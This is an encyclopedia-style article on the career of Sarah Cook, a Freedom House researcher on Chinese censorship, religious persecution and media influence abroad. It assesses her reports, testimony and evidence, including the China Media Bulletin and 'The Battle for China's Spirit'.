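# Sarah Cook: career and work of a China media-freedom researcher

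## Education, early work and posts at Freedom House

Sarah Cook is an American researcher who studies censorship, religious repression and foreign influence by the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). She worked for many years at Freedom House, a US non-profit that researches and advocates political rights and civil liberties. She directed its China Media Bulletin, a digest of news and analysis on media freedom in English and Chinese, and wrote several long special reports on China. She is now an independent researcher and consultant and writes the newsletter *UnderReported China*.

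According to *Sarah Cook*, a staff biography that Freedom House revised after she left, Cook took a BA in international relations at Pomona College in California. She then went to London on a Marshall Scholarship, which the British government offers to American graduates, and earned master's degrees in politics and international law from the School of Oriental and African Studies.

Before joining Freedom House, Cook twice went to Geneva as a delegate to the United Nations Human Rights Commission for an NGO concerned with religious freedom in China. The biography doesn't name the NGO or give the years, but the UN replaced the Commission with the Human Rights Council in 2006, so both visits must date from that year or earlier. This fits her statement in *Welcome to UnderReported China*, which launched her newsletter in August 2024, that she had worked on human rights, technology and media freedom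 in China for more than 20 years (Cook, 2024).

### Gao Zhisheng's memoir

Early in her career, Cook also co-edited the English translation of *A China More Just*, a memoir by the Chinese rights lawyer Gao Zhisheng, which Broad Press published in 2007. In it, Gao describes how police and security officers harassed him while he defended followers of the spiritual movement Falun Gong, which involves meditation and breathing exercises and which the Chinese government banned in 1999. According to openDemocracy, he wanted readers to connect his story to that of the whole country.

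Gao taught himself law. His clients included Falun Gong practitioners, Christians, members of ethnic minorities and farmers, according to a staff member of the Congressional-Executive Commission on China, speaking at a roundtable that the commission published as *China's Policies Toward Spiritual Movements* (2010). The commission, a US government body, monitors human rights and the rule of law in China. In 2004 Gao sent an open letter about Falun Gong to the National People's Congress, China's legislature. A fellow lawyer recalled in Amnesty International's *The Bravest Lawyer in China* (2019) that nobody else had dared to speak up for the group, and that China then had no more than 20 active human rights lawyers.

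In one of her earliest remarks in the press, Cook told Christianity Today that these lawyers were trying to put the rights already written into Chinese law first, "including above the Party" (*China's Conscience Missing in Action*, 2009). By then Gao had disappeared. His wife, Geng He, had fled China with their two children less than a month before, and the United States had given them asylum.

Gao Zhisheng reappeared in late March 2010, after 14 months, and told foreign reporters that he had given up campaigning in the hope of seeing his family again. By mid-April he was missing again, according to the Congressional-Executive Commission on China's *Chinese Human Rights Defender Gao Zhisheng Disappears Again* (2010). He was later sentenced to prison and then confined in his home town in northern Shaanxi province. He escaped on 13 August 2017 and vanished in neighbouring Shanxi, according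 to *Eighth Anniversary of Lawyer Gao Zhisheng’s Disappearance* (2025) by ChinaAid, a Christian organisation that campaigns for religious freedom in China. ChinaAid's *‘Where is he?’* (2026) reported that nine years after he vanished, his wife still did not know whether he was alive or where he was.

This is why his name appeared in the first issue of Cook's newsletter, on the seventh anniversary of his disappearance. She promised that each issue would mention political and religious prisoners "whom the world must not forget". She had given a more practical reason in *Testimony on Tibet*, her 2017 submission to a congressional human rights body, where she wrote that former political prisoners consistently reported better treatment after foreign officials raised their cases, and that some even went free. This evidence obviously leaves out prisoners who never got out or could not tell anyone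 about their treatment. Gao's case is difficult for her argument because years of foreign attention have not even established whether he is alive, though nobody can know how he would have fared without that attention.

### From research analyst to research director

Cook's job titles are easiest to trace through biographies that are dated or attached to a dated hearing. Undated pages can be misleading. For example, *Sarah Cook*, her author page at the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, still lists her as an Asia research analyst, although it includes an article of hers about censorship in 2021.

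She probably joined Freedom House between 2007 and 2009. The journalist Jeremy Goldkorn wrote in his introduction to an interview with her that she had tracked media and internet freedom in China since 2007 (Goldkorn, in *Beijing’s global media influence machine*). In October 2009, Christianity Today quoted her as a researcher in the organisation's New York office.

The fullest early description of Cook's work comes from the June 2010 roundtable, when she was Asia research analyst and assistant editor of *Freedom on the Net*, Freedom House's index of internet freedom. She had also been East Asia analyst for two other annual surveys, *Freedom of the Press* and *Freedom in the World*. Her research covered East Asia, Indochina and the Middle East, and included fact-finding trips to Hong Kong and Taiwan. She was finishing an article on the 610 Office, which the CCP set up to suppress Falun Gong.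 The finished article appears to be "The 610 Office: Policing the Chinese Spirit", which is on the Jamestown Foundation's list.

By December 2012 she was a senior research analyst, according to the witness list in the Congressional-Executive Commission on China's *Falun Gong in China* (2012). *Sarah Cook*, a biography from about 2014 by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, lists her as senior research analyst for East Asia and manager of the China Media Bulletin's editorial team. The commission's 2017 version gives the same title, but lists her as director of the bulletin and credits her with three special reports.

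She kept the title through 2018. It appears in the record of an April hearing of the Congressional-Executive Commission on China, *Digital Authoritarianism and the Global Threat to Free Speech* (2018), and in her September testimony to a House subcommittee, *China's Cyber Superpower Strategy* (2018). By January 2020, "China, Hong Kong, and Taiwan" had replaced "East Asia" in her title, as shown on the title page of her special report *Beijing's Global Megaphone* (2020).

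Cook was promoted to research director for the same three places later that year. Olivia Enos of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, introduced her by that title on 18 November in *Soft Power, Disinformation, and Censorship featuring Sarah Cook* (2020). Cook still held the post in March 2022, when she testified to a Senate subcommittee (*Freedom of Expression in Asia*, 2022), and in November 2022, when Goldkorn interviewed her.

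### Leaving Freedom House

Cook stopped being Freedom House's China research director before she left the organization. Its biography of her says that she was research director "until 2023" and no longer works there. When she testified to the Economic and Security Review Commission on 23 March 2023, she was senior advisor for China, Hong Kong and Taiwan, the title given on *Chinese Government Influence over Foreign and Chinese Diaspora Media* (2023). The commission's biography for that hearing, *Sarah Cook*, already describes the directorship in the past tense. In August 2024, Cook wrote that she had been China research director "until early last year". She therefore left the directorship in about the first twelve weeks of 2023.

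She stayed on as an adviser for at least six more months. Her written statement of July 2023, *Emerging pressures on US businesses and risks of complicity with Beijing’s censorship* (2023), and her testimony of 27 September, *Countering China’s Malign Influence Operations in the United States* (2023), both list her as "Senior Advisor". It is unclear exactly when she left Freedom House altogether, but by the end of August 2024 she was writing as an independent researcher and consultant. Neither Freedom House's biography nor Cook's launch post gives a reason for the change.

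Her successor as research director was Yaqiu Wang, who grew up in China and had worked on internet censorship and freedom of expression as senior China researcher at Human Rights Watch, according to a biography from the Tibet Office. Wang does not seem to have taken over immediately, because Human Rights Watch's *Yaqiu Wang* lists an article by her from 14 August 2023, nearly five months after Cook had appeared under the title of adviser. Wang was in the post by 12 September 2024, when she gave the Senate testimony *Supporting Activists against CCP Repression* (2024). She has since left, and ChinaFile's *Yaqiu Wang*, last updated in March 2026, describes her as a fellow at the University of Chicago.

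### Appearances before congressional bodies

Cook spoke at at least nine hearings and roundtables of congressional bodies between 2010 and 2023, and sent written statements to at least two others.

| Date | Body | Subject |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 18 June 2010 | Congressional-Executive Commission on China (roundtable) | China's policies toward spiritual movements |
| 18 December 2012 | Congressional-Executive Commission on China | The persecution of Falun Gong |
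| 2014 | U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission | Stability in China and the lessons of Tiananmen |
| 2017 | U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission | China's information controls, global media influence and cyber warfare strategy |
| 2017 | Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, written submission by Cook | Religious freedom in Tibet |
| 26 April 2018 | Congressional-Executive Commission on China | Digital authoritarianism and free speech |
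| 26 September 2018 | House Oversight subcommittee on information technology, testimony by Cook | China and US leadership in advanced technology |
| 30 March 2022 | Senate Foreign Relations subcommittee on Asia, testimony by Cook | Freedom of expression in Asia |
| 23 March 2023 | U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, testimony by Cook | China's global influence and interference |
| 11 July 2023 | Congressional-Executive Commission on China, written statement by Cook | Corporate complicity in human rights violations |
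| 27 September 2023 | Senate Intelligence Committee, testimony by Cook | Chinese influence operations in the United States |

### Freedom House's ratings, money and critics

Cook gave most of this testimony as a Freedom House employee, so the organisation's methods and interests affect how far the testimony can be trusted. Freedom House was founded in 1941 and is best known for rating countries. For *Freedom in the World*, its main annual survey, analysts answer 25 questions about each country or territory and award up to four points on each, for a maximum of 100. Ten questions cover political rights, such as free elections, and fifteen cover civil liberties, such as free expression and fair trials. The combination of the two subtotals determines whether Freedom House rates a place Free, Partly Free or Not Free. The analyst who drafts a country's report also proposes its scores, which staff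 and outside advisers then review. *Freedom on the Net* has its own 100-point scale.

In her 2022 Senate testimony, Cook cited Hong Kong's fall from 55 points to 43 in the two years after Beijing imposed the National Security Law, under which the authorities prosecuted opposition politicians and drove major independent news outlets to close. She also cited China's fall from 17 points to 10 on the internet scale over a decade, and its last place in the world for seven years running. These scores are expert judgements. Hong Kong's twelve-point fall, alongside mass arrests, is easy to defend, but a change of one or two points depends much more on who did the scoring.

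US government grants have long supplied most of Freedom House's income, and the organisation also lobbies that government. Critics' usual objection is that this biases both its ratings and its choice of targets. Cook's own work shows how close the roles of grant recipient and lobbyist can be. In her 2017 submission on Tibet, she asked members of Congress to impose visa bans and asset freezes on abusive Chinese officials and to support "adequate and robust funding" for democracy and rights programmes, the field in which her employer worked.

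Freedom House presents itself as independent of government and party. Its vice president for research, Adrian Shahbaz, called it nonprofit and nonpartisan in testimony to a House trade subcommittee, *Protecting American Innovation by Establishing and Enforcing Strong Digital Trade Rules* (2024). Its advocacy director, Annie Wilcox Boyajian, called it an "independent watchdog organization" in International Policy Digest's interview *Freedom House on China's Hong Kong Crackdown*. She added that it would use its research to monitor Hong Kong and its advocacy to push for a strong US response.

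Freedom House's description of itself cannot settle the question of bias, but its ratings offer a partial test. In 2021 it lowered India, which Washington was courting as a partner against China, from Free to Partly Free. A simple bias towards America's friends does not easily explain that decision. The downgrade is weaker evidence about the choice of subjects, because a funder can influence which country gets a monthly bulletin and a series of special reports without changing any scores. For Cook's China work, influence over the choice of subjects is the more serious concern. The best check is whether the incidents in her reports happened as described, since a reader can accept those accounts and still reject her recommendations to Congress.

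Beijing responded by sanctioning Freedom House and several other organisations in December 2019, and in 2020 it sanctioned Freedom House's president, Michael Abramowitz, and ten other Americans. Boyajian took the 2020 sanctions as a tribute both to the US sanctions on Chinese and Hong Kong officials and to the work of the people Beijing had targeted. The US sanctions are a plausible motive, since Beijing was responding to them. But Beijing's sanctions do not show the value of the targets' work, because retaliation against well-known Americans would have looked much the same whatever the quality of their research.

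## The China Media Bulletin and the reports on repression inside China

### The China Media Bulletin

Cook's longest-running project at Freedom House was the China Media Bulletin, which probably began around the start of 2011. Freedom House's online archive, *Past Issues*, doesn't date the first issue, but it lists a special feature on 2011 just after the first 43 issues, which suggests a nearly weekly schedule that year. Issues later became less frequent, and Freedom House described the bulletin as biweekly in January 2015 and monthly in February 2017, although it had published only eight issues in 2016.

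The April 2021 issue was titled "Retooling censorship, Xinjiang cotton, Hong Kong press freedom". That year Cook, then at Freedom House, also wrote about the "retooling" of censorship for China Brief, a journal of the Jamestown Foundation. The shared wording suggests that both pieces came from the same research. She began the article by citing a Chinese gaming industry site, which had reported that the CCP's Central Propaganda Department was testing a system for reviewing and scoring online games. She then wrote that the whole censorship system was changing "at a brisk pace".

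Issue 183, published in August 2024 after Yaqiu Wang had replaced Cook, contains all the bulletin's standard parts. It opens with a signed analysis, followed by short news items under four headings: censorship and surveillance, harassment and detentions, Hong Kong, and events beyond China. It ends with links to tools for getting around China's internet filters and advice on helping prisoners.

*To Combat Beijing's Influence Operations, US Officials Need Sharper Tools* (Wang, 2024) began with the arrest of Linda Sun, a former aide to New York's governor, whom US prosecutors accused of secretly working for the Chinese government. Wang highlighted the allegation that Sun had cut a mention of abuses against the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in the Xinjiang region, from a speech by the governor. She connected it to Freedom House's earlier research, called for reform of the US law on foreign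 agents, and urged US authorities to win the trust of Chinese communities in the United States. The Diplomat, a magazine on Asian affairs, also published the article.

One of the news items follows a government plan for a national internet ID, announced on 26 July 2024. Within a week, 67 apps had begun testing it. Internet users objected, censors removed more than eight critical articles, and the social media platform Weibo banned the accounts of two professors who had criticized the plan. On 27 August the authorities responded that the ID would be optional. The editors drew on official notices, Chinese news outlets, deleted posts, rights groups and the foreign press for items like this.

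Editors choose which incidents to include in a digest of this kind, so it is poor evidence about whether censorship is increasing, though it is good evidence that a particular act of censorship took place.

As of September 2026, the most recent issue in Freedom House's archive was from 31 January 2025. Freedom House had posted no closure notice there, so the bulletin seems to have stopped without an announcement.

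### *The Politburo's Predicament*

Cook's special reports tried to measure change over time. In *The Politburo’s Predicament*, Cook (2015) compared Xi Jinping's first year and a half as party leader, from November 2012, with his predecessor Hu Jintao's last years in the role. Her team read hundreds of official documents, censorship orders and human rights reports, and interviewed about 30 lawyers, bloggers, activists and scholars.

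The most original evidence came from China Digital Times, a California website that publishes leaked instructions to Chinese news outlets and websites. Cook's team analysed 318 instructions from the central authorities. Of these, 185 only restricted coverage, 24 only required outlets to promote something, and 109 did both. Seventy-four required outlets to follow Xinhua, the state news agency. Cook concluded that the party often preferred to publish its own version first and make other outlets copy it.

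The most common subject of the instructions was wrongdoing by officials (72), followed by apparently harmless official activity (56) and public health and safety (52). One instruction required websites to delete a music video because a "Free Tibet" scarf appeared 49 seconds in.

Cook also found that 280 of the instructions dealt with news reports and only 34 with user comments, which she took as a sign that controlling the facts was a priority. The sample makes this less surprising, since instructions to news outlets and portals will mostly be about news. She contrasted this with a Harvard study of deleted Weibo posts, which had found that censors concentrated on calls for collective action. The two results are compatible because they come from different parts of the censorship system. The leaked instructions are also an incomplete sample, and nobody outside China Digital Times could easily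 check whether they were genuine, although Cook noted that they often matched visible changes in coverage.

Her team assessed repression more broadly by sorting its targets into 17 categories and comparing the two years before November 2012 with the period after it. Repression had increased for 11 categories, stayed level for five and eased slightly for one, people who petition the authorities over grievances. The summary reports the "11 of 17" figure, but the detailed table rates six of those increases as "minor". The five larger increases affected grassroots activists, online opinion leaders, ordinary internet users, party officials and Uyghurs. The count also doesn't measure severity. Falun Gong practitioners fell under "consistent" because their treatment had been harsh all along.

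In her central argument, Cook says the party had limited its own violence since the Tiananmen massacre of 1989. It kept the harshest treatment for a small share of the population, suppressed news of abuses, and blamed local officials for them. Xi upset this arrangement by also targeting businesspeople and clergy from state-approved churches, which gave more people reason to resent the party. He also took personal charge of internal security, which made it harder to blame anyone below him.

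Resentment then leads to resistance, and the party responds with more repression, which Cook called a "vicious circle". Secrecy makes the problem worse, because the party has to hide how severe its punishments are to keep its legitimacy, but also has to let people know about them to deter anyone.

Her clearest example is Li Lankui, a Falun Gong practitioner whom police in Hebei province detained in June 2012. About 700 people signed a petition for his release. The authorities targeted the organisers, but more petitions followed, and by early 2013 the latest had nearly 11,000 signatures. The 11,000 figure comes from Falun Gong's own information centre. Activists told Cook that few such petitions got anyone released.

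Cook's boldest claim was that people were becoming less afraid. She pointed out that nearly all the activists and lawyers the authorities had rounded up in 2011 had gone back to their work, and that some police officers and censors were quietly refusing orders. When her researchers looked for 14 articles that censors had ordered websites to delete, they found nine still online more than a month later. But many of her interviewees were activists and rights lawyers, and people who have given up out of fear are much harder to find. Cook still listed diminishing fear among her key findings, but conceded in the body of the report that her analysis involved some speculation about scale.

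### Repression and fear after 2015

Cook was right that repression would grow. She had put the chance of liberalisation from above at "slim to none". In July 2015, six months after she published, police began detaining or questioning about 300 rights lawyers and their associates, and mass detention in Xinjiang followed. Her argument also has support in scholarship on how the party adapted after 1989. Some scholars see rising repression as a sign that the party's other methods of staying in power are reaching their limits.

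The 2015 arrests of lawyers count against her claim about fear. One lawyer had told her that the work was becoming less risky because there was "safety in numbers", but the arrests showed that the authorities could go after the whole profession at once. Its growing numbers may even have made it a more attractive target.

Some evidence also supports her view. In November 2022 crowds in several cities protested against COVID lockdowns, some of them calling for Xi to step down, and the government dropped most of its controls within weeks. The government also partly retreated from its 2024 internet ID plan after open criticism. But in both cases the state punished people along the way or afterwards. In January 2024 police arrested Chen Pinlin, who had made a documentary about the 2022 protests. In August 2024 police in Fujian province punished a man for using software four years earlier to reach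 foreign websites.

On balance, repression has led to more repression, as Cook expected, but there is much less evidence that this has weakened the party's hold on power. Xi began a third term as leader in 2022. Her theory is hard to refute because she gave no timescale, and both protests and crackdowns count as confirmation. The strongest evidence against it would be a long period in which repression rose and open resistance fell, and the years after 2015 look much like that for rights lawyers.

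### *The Battle for China's Spirit*

Two years later Cook applied a similar argument to religion in *The Battle for China’s Spirit* (2017), which covered seven religious groups from November 2012 to November 2016. Five anonymous specialists helped with the research, and the Bradley Foundation, a private American foundation, paid for it.

The report rates persecution on a five-step scale from "very low" to "very high". Researchers and academic advisers used their judgement to assign the ratings, drawing on the chapter on each group and a checklist of 24 controls, which range from limits on training clergy to bans on core beliefs, widespread torture and extrajudicial killing. The table below combines the checklist with Cook's estimates of the number of believers and her view of whether persecution had changed.

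| Group | Believers (millions) | Controls present | Change in persecution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese Buddhists | 185–250 | 8 of 24, with Taoists | None |
| Taoists | No estimate | 8 of 24, with Chinese Buddhists | None |
| Protestants | 60–80 | 18 of 24, with Catholics | Increase |
| Catholics | 12 | 18 of 24, with Protestants | Minor decrease |
| Hui Muslims | 12 | Not scored | Minor increase |
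| Uyghur Muslims | 11 | 21 of 22 | Increase |
| Tibetan Buddhists | 6–8 | 22 of 24 | Minor increase |
| Falun Gong practitioners | 7–20 | 18 of 18 | Minor decrease |

The checklist makes the ratings easier to follow, but it is a crude measure. A limit on ordinations counts as much as a killing, and Protestants and Catholics share a score even though Cook thought their situations were moving in opposite directions. The totals differ because some controls do not apply to every group. Falun Gong, for instance, has no clergy or places of worship.

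The numbers of believers are even less certain. Official statistics leave out anyone under 18 and anyone who worships at an unregistered site. They count Muslims and Tibetan Buddhists by ethnicity, as if everyone in an ethnic group shared its religion. Many Chinese also mix Buddhist, Taoist and folk practices. In a 2007 survey, 12 million adults clearly identified with Taoism, but 173 million had taken part in some Taoist practice.

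Falun Gong was the hardest group to count because it has been illegal since 1999. Cook's team made two estimates. For the first, they assumed that 10 percent of the 70 to 100 million people who reportedly practised before the ban had resumed, which gives 7 to 10 million. The 10 percent came from a 2009 plan in Jiangxi province that set officials a target of keeping "recidivists" below that share. One province's target is weak evidence of how many people returned to the practice nationwide.

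The second estimate started from a claim by Minghui, a Falun Gong website, that about 200,000 secure connections in China were exchanging material with it. Activists said each connection served several dozen people, which again gives roughly 7 to 10 million. The agreement between the estimates adds only limited support, since "several dozen" could produce a wide range of totals and both numbers came from within the movement.

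These uncertainties affect the report's best-known finding. Cook wrote that at least 100 million people, nearly a third of China's believers, belonged to groups facing "high" or "very high" persecution: Protestants, Tibetan Buddhists, Uyghur Muslims and Falun Gong practitioners. Her own estimates for the four groups add up to between 84 and 119 million, so "about 100 million" would be fair, but "at least" is too strong. Protestants make up most of the total, and if their rating had been "moderate", the figure would have dropped to between 24 and 39 million. The figure also counts everyone in these groups, including many who may never have had trouble with the police. Cook wrote that ordinary believers in many parts of China did not necessarily feel constrained.

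Her evidence on imprisonment is firmer. The researchers used court verdicts, news reports and rights groups' records to identify at least 1,400 people whom courts had sent to prison over their faith since November 2012, including more than 900 Falun Gong practitioners. The count leaves out Uyghurs because the researchers could not separate religious cases from other security trials.

### The unofficial market and religious resistance

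Cook argued that the party's limits on religion had created an "enormous black market". The state approves too few clergy and places of worship to meet demand, so believers turn to unapproved ones. Even Taoism, the religion with the lowest persecution rating, reportedly had more than 20,000 unregistered sites in Fujian province in 2014, compared with 1,263 registered ones. Some small temples wanted to register but lacked the required property records or certified clergy.

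"Black market" is a slightly misleading name for unregistered worship, since local officials often knew about it and let it continue. Believers were still at risk, because a new campaign or a new official could end the tolerance at any time.

Believers also resisted in many ways. Some Uyghurs blackened their curtains so that they could eat unseen before dawn during Ramadan, the Muslim month of fasting. Buddhist monks shut their monastery to visitors to stop officials from turning it into a business, and Christians formed human walls around churches to stop workers from removing the crosses. Falun Gong practitioners contacted hundreds of thousands of police officers, prosecutors and judges to persuade them not to take part in the campaign. Cook thought that this and Xi's purge of Zhou Yongkang, the former security chief, had helped to reduce persecution in some places, but she could not separate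 the effects of the two.

She ended her overview by predicting that an unreformed CCP would "ultimately lose" the battle for China's spirit. In September 2018, China and the Vatican signed a provisional agreement on appointing bishops, as she had thought they might. But in Xinjiang, the state went much further than the incidents in her report had suggested. Leibold wrote in *The Spectre of Insecurity* that it was holding more than one million Uyghurs and other Muslims in prison-like camps. Outside investigators have found an estimate of about a million plausible, though nobody has been able to verify it.

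Cook was right about the direction of persecution in Xinjiang, where she had already recorded an increase. But the camps also showed a weakness in her prediction. The survival of a religion is not by itself a defeat for the CCP, because people can keep their beliefs through mass detention while the party keeps what it cares about more, such as political control of the region.

### From Falun Gong to Xinjiang

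Cook had reason to see Xinjiang as part of a longer history because she had studied the campaign against Falun Gong for years. *The 610 Office* (Cook and Lemish, 2011) uses local government websites and a Chinese business magazine to describe the party body that led that campaign. Bitter Winter, a magazine on religious freedom, called the article important and drew on its argument that the office followed a familiar party practice of creating a special group for a problem its leaders consider urgent. The party dissolved the office in 2018 and handed its work to the Ministry of Public Security.

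The campaign's aim was "transformation", the party's word for making practitioners renounce their beliefs. Cook's two special reports describe the methods: torture, psychological pressure and repeated written "thought reports". Local officials had quotas to meet. After China abolished its "re-education through labour" camps in 2013, the authorities sent some practitioners to prison through the courts and others to "legal education centres", where they could hold people without trial.

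In *The Learning Curve*, published in China Brief in early 2019, Cook compared this campaign with the camps in Xinjiang. She argued that officials were applying lessons from earlier transformation campaigns to Uyghurs and other Muslims. The name was similar too, since the Xinjiang camps included "transformation through education" compounds. Her comparison makes the camps look less like a sudden invention and suggests that methods the party develops against one unpopular group can later be used against a much larger one.

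Other researchers have stressed different origins. The legal scholar Jerome Cohen praised Cook's article, but his *Xinjiang and “re-education”* also looked back to the 1950s, when the new Communist government tried to reform prisoners through labour. Leibold, who worked from official Chinese sources, emphasised the leadership's fear of unrest and its belief that accommodating ethnic minorities had failed. In the Victims of Communism Memorial Foundation's *Innovating Repression*, Adrian Zenz used internal documents to trace the camps to a "strike hard" campaign Beijing ordered in 2014, and argued that Xi and the central government directed the camps.

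These accounts mostly address different questions. Leibold and Zenz explain why the party decided to detain so many people and who gave the orders, while Cook focuses more on where officials learned to do it. Cohen's history poses a greater problem for her argument, because both campaigns could have inherited their language and methods from the 1950s. Her claim that officials learned from one campaign how to run the other therefore depends on evidence that particular officials, rules or training methods passed from the Falun Gong campaign to Xinjiang.

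## Research on Chinese influence over media in other countries

Cook also spent about ten years studying how far the CCP shapes what people outside China read and watch. In 2013 she collected cases of pressure on news outlets, in 2020 she categorized the party's methods, and in 2022 she and a much larger team compared 30 countries.

### *The Long Shadow of Chinese Censorship*

Cook's *The Long Shadow of Chinese Censorship* (2013) uses case studies and interviews to examine how the Chinese Communist Party's censorship reached news outlets based outside mainland China. The Center for International Media Assistance published the report. The center is part of the National Endowment for Democracy, a foundation funded by the US government. The report covers six types of outlet: major international media; local media in Asia, Africa and Latin America; mainstream media in Hong Kong; mainstream media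 in Taiwan; outlets serving Chinese communities abroad; and exile outlets that send uncensored news into China.

Cook found four kinds of pressure on media outside China. Chinese officials obstruct journalists directly, for example by delaying a visa, blocking a website or phoning an editor to complain. They offer media owners business rewards or threaten them with losses to get them to censor their own staff. They also work through third parties such as advertisers, satellite companies and foreign governments. The fourth kind consists of cyberattacks and physical assaults that serve the Chinese Communist Party's aims, although nobody can conclusively trace them to the central authorities.

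One of Cook's third-party cases involved the French satellite company Eutelsat. In 2008, Eutelsat cut off broadcasts into China by New Tang Dynasty Television (NTDTV), a station founded by Chinese American followers of Falun Gong. It did so to "show a good gesture to the Chinese government", and apparently got the chance to broadcast Xinhua's English channel in Europe.

China's ambassador to the United States urged the chief editor of Bloomberg, the American financial news company, to withhold a story about Xi Jinping. Bloomberg published the story, on the wealth of Xi's family, in June 2012 and suffered reprisals. This indirect pressure seems to have worked. In November 2013, a month after Cook's report came out, Bloomberg executives reportedly killed a story about the businessman Wang Jianlin and his ties to China's leaders. The company's chairman later hinted that it would not pursue similar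 investigations.

Cook (2017) wrote in *Chinese Government Influence on the U.S. Media Landscape*, her testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, that The New York Times later hired the main reporter on the Wang story and published its own exposé in 2015. In 2016 the reporter noticed that Bloomberg had put the story about Xi's family behind a paywall, while an article from the same year about poverty in India was still free. So the pressure changed what Bloomberg was willing to investigate, but the Wang story still reached the public.

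The case fits Cook's main finding in 2013, that indirect methods were more common than direct obstruction and often more effective. She had no way of counting indirect methods, so the finding rests on her reading of the interviews and cases. It is plausible because indirect pressure is easy to undercount. An editor who quietly drops an idea may never tell anyone, whereas someone who takes a call from an embassy can report it.

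Cook later updated the study in a paper also called *The Long Shadow of Chinese Censorship*. Since Xi took power in November 2012, the China Media Bulletin had recorded more than 40 instances of Chinese controls harming free expression abroad. She was surprised to find that the party was especially wary of Chinese-language talk shows and political commentary. In Asia, Africa and Latin America, it still seemed to prefer spreading its own material over putting heavy pressure on local outlets.

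### *Beijing's Global Megaphone*

By January 2020 Cook thought this restraint was weakening. In *Beijing's Global Megaphone*, she wrote that Chinese officials were using economic pressure more often to silence criticism in local-language media, particularly where Chinese companies had invested. The report covers the period since early 2017 and draws on scholarly research, news reports, interviews and Chinese official documents. It divides the party's methods into propaganda, censorship and control over the systems that deliver content, and treats disinformation as a form of propaganda.

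Propaganda is the active promotion of content from the Chinese government and from outlets friendly to it. Cook accepted some of this as ordinary diplomacy, such as an ambassador's opinion article, but objected when Chinese state media hid the source or funding of their content. Shortly before the 2018 US midterm elections, the state newspaper *China Daily* paid for a four-page supplement in Iowa's *Des Moines Register*. The front page carried a warning that President Trump's trade war would hurt American soybean farmers. The supplement did disclose that *China Daily* was an official Chinese publication, and Cook said such disclosure was rare.

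Disinformation campaigns spread falsehoods through social media accounts that conceal who runs them. In August 2019 Twitter removed more than 900 accounts that it linked to a Chinese state campaign against protesters in Hong Kong. Outside researchers found that the network had been attacking critics of the Chinese government since 2017. Its operators had often bought old spam accounts, and many of the most-shared posts were about sport or pornography.

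Censorship covers both suppressing information and obstructing critical outlets. In 2013, two companies with ties to the Chinese government and its media bought 20 percent of Independent Media, South Africa's second-largest media firm. Five years later, the group abruptly cancelled Azad Essa's weekly column after he wrote about the mass detention of Muslims in Xinjiang. The timing suggests a connection but does not show whether anyone in China asked for the cancellation.

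A company that controls delivery systems has power over which news people can get. The Chinese company StarTimes had more than 10 million digital television subscribers in 30 African countries. In Kenya, Uganda and Nigeria, its basic packages included Chinese state television, but viewers had to pay more for international channels such as the BBC.

These examples show that each method exists, but Cook selected them, so they are weak evidence of how often Chinese officials and companies use it. Her warnings about delivery systems were also partly about the future. She acknowledged that nobody had systematically tested the browsers on Chinese-made phones for censorship, and that TikTok's rules needed more testing.

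### *Beijing's Global Media Influence*

Freedom House's *Beijing's Global Media Influence 2022* (2022) covers 30 countries in six regions from January 2019 to December 2021. It uses the same questions for every country to avoid relying on selected examples. Freedom House chose only countries it rated Free or Partly Free, because it wanted to see how relatively open societies responded to Beijing's influence. More than 40 analysts, advisers and reviewers took part, including at least one local researcher for each country.

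Cook told the Economic and Security Review Commission in March 2023 that the researchers had given each country two scores. One measured the scale and scope of the party's efforts to influence the media, and the other measured the local response and the underlying strength of the media. Freedom House compared the two scores to classify the country as Resilient or Vulnerable, so a country could face an intense campaign and still count as Resilient.

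| Finding | Countries, out of 30 |
| --- | --- |
| Influence efforts "High" or "Very High" | 16 |
| Influence efforts "Notable" | 10 |
| Influence efforts "Low" | 4 |
| Efforts increased during the period | 18 |
| At least one case of intimidation or censorship | 24 |
| At least one disinformation campaign using fake accounts | 9 |
| Journalists reportedly censored themselves or became more cautious | 18 |
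| At least one act of pushback that reduced Beijing's impact | 30 |
| Resilient | 15 |
| Vulnerable | 15 |

A single incident can be enough to count a country in several of these totals. One angry call from an embassy puts a country among the 24, and one critical investigation by a local newspaper can put it among the 30. The totals show how many countries had seen the methods or the resistance, but not how common either was within a country.

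According to the report, state-owned or pro-Beijing outlets played a dominant role in the news available to Chinese speakers in 28 countries, but Cook gave the figure as 24 in her testimony six months later. One of the numbers is probably a mistake, though either supports her general point.

Freedom House judged Nigeria the most vulnerable of the 30 countries. An editor there told the researchers that the Chinese embassy paid journalists to avoid critical stories and held breakfast meetings with editors. The claim about payments comes from this one anonymous interview. Journalists also accused Opera News, a Chinese-owned news app, of taking down their stories about Nigerian affairs. Nigeria had some defences. Reporters used its freedom of information law to investigate Chinese involvement in the country, and the public reacted angrily when the media exposed corrupt deals with links to China.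 The classification suggests that Freedom House thought these defences too weak for the pressure Nigeria faced.

Taiwan faced the most intense campaign in the study and had the strongest response. Its citizens held mass demonstrations against pro-Beijing media, and civil society groups trained journalists and investigated disinformation. Kenya also resisted. Its Media Council reprimanded the public broadcaster for airing unlabelled Chinese propaganda. According to Freedom House, Chinese diplomats in Kenya had handed out smartphones, shopping vouchers and paid trips in exchange for positive coverage.

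Freedom House credits the whole 2022 report to Cook, Angeli Datt, Ellie Young and B.C. Han. Cook wrote the global essays, including the overview and the essay on intimidation and censorship. Datt wrote the Nigeria study with Emeka Umejei, Young wrote the Argentina study with an anonymous analyst, and Han wrote the Italy study with Laura Harth. Much of the evidence was therefore other people's work, and Cook's main contribution was to draw global conclusions from it.

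### Advice to Congress

Cook's 2017 testimony contains her most detailed recommendations on foreign media influence. She wanted the US government to investigate reports that Chinese diplomats had pressured editors, journalists or advertisers, and to expel diplomats in confirmed serious cases. She asked Congress to examine how Chinese state television came to dominate Chinese-language cable. She also called for clearer labels on content that foreign governments pay for, and for closer scrutiny of Chinese purchases of US media companies.

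Cook also recommended enforcing the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires people and organisations working for foreign governments to register and disclose their activities. She used such disclosures in her own research, reporting from the filings of China Daily's US distributor that it had spent more than $15 million in 2017 and 2018 to influence American policy and opinion.

The US government later tightened enforcement of its foreign-agent registration rules. In September 2018 the Justice Department urged Xinhua and CGTN, China's international television network, to register as foreign agents, and CGTN had registered by February 2019. Cook was one of many people calling for tighter enforcement, so her influence on the decision is unclear. In 2022 she wrote that stronger enforcement seemed to have made American newspapers more reluctant to publish Chinese state content.

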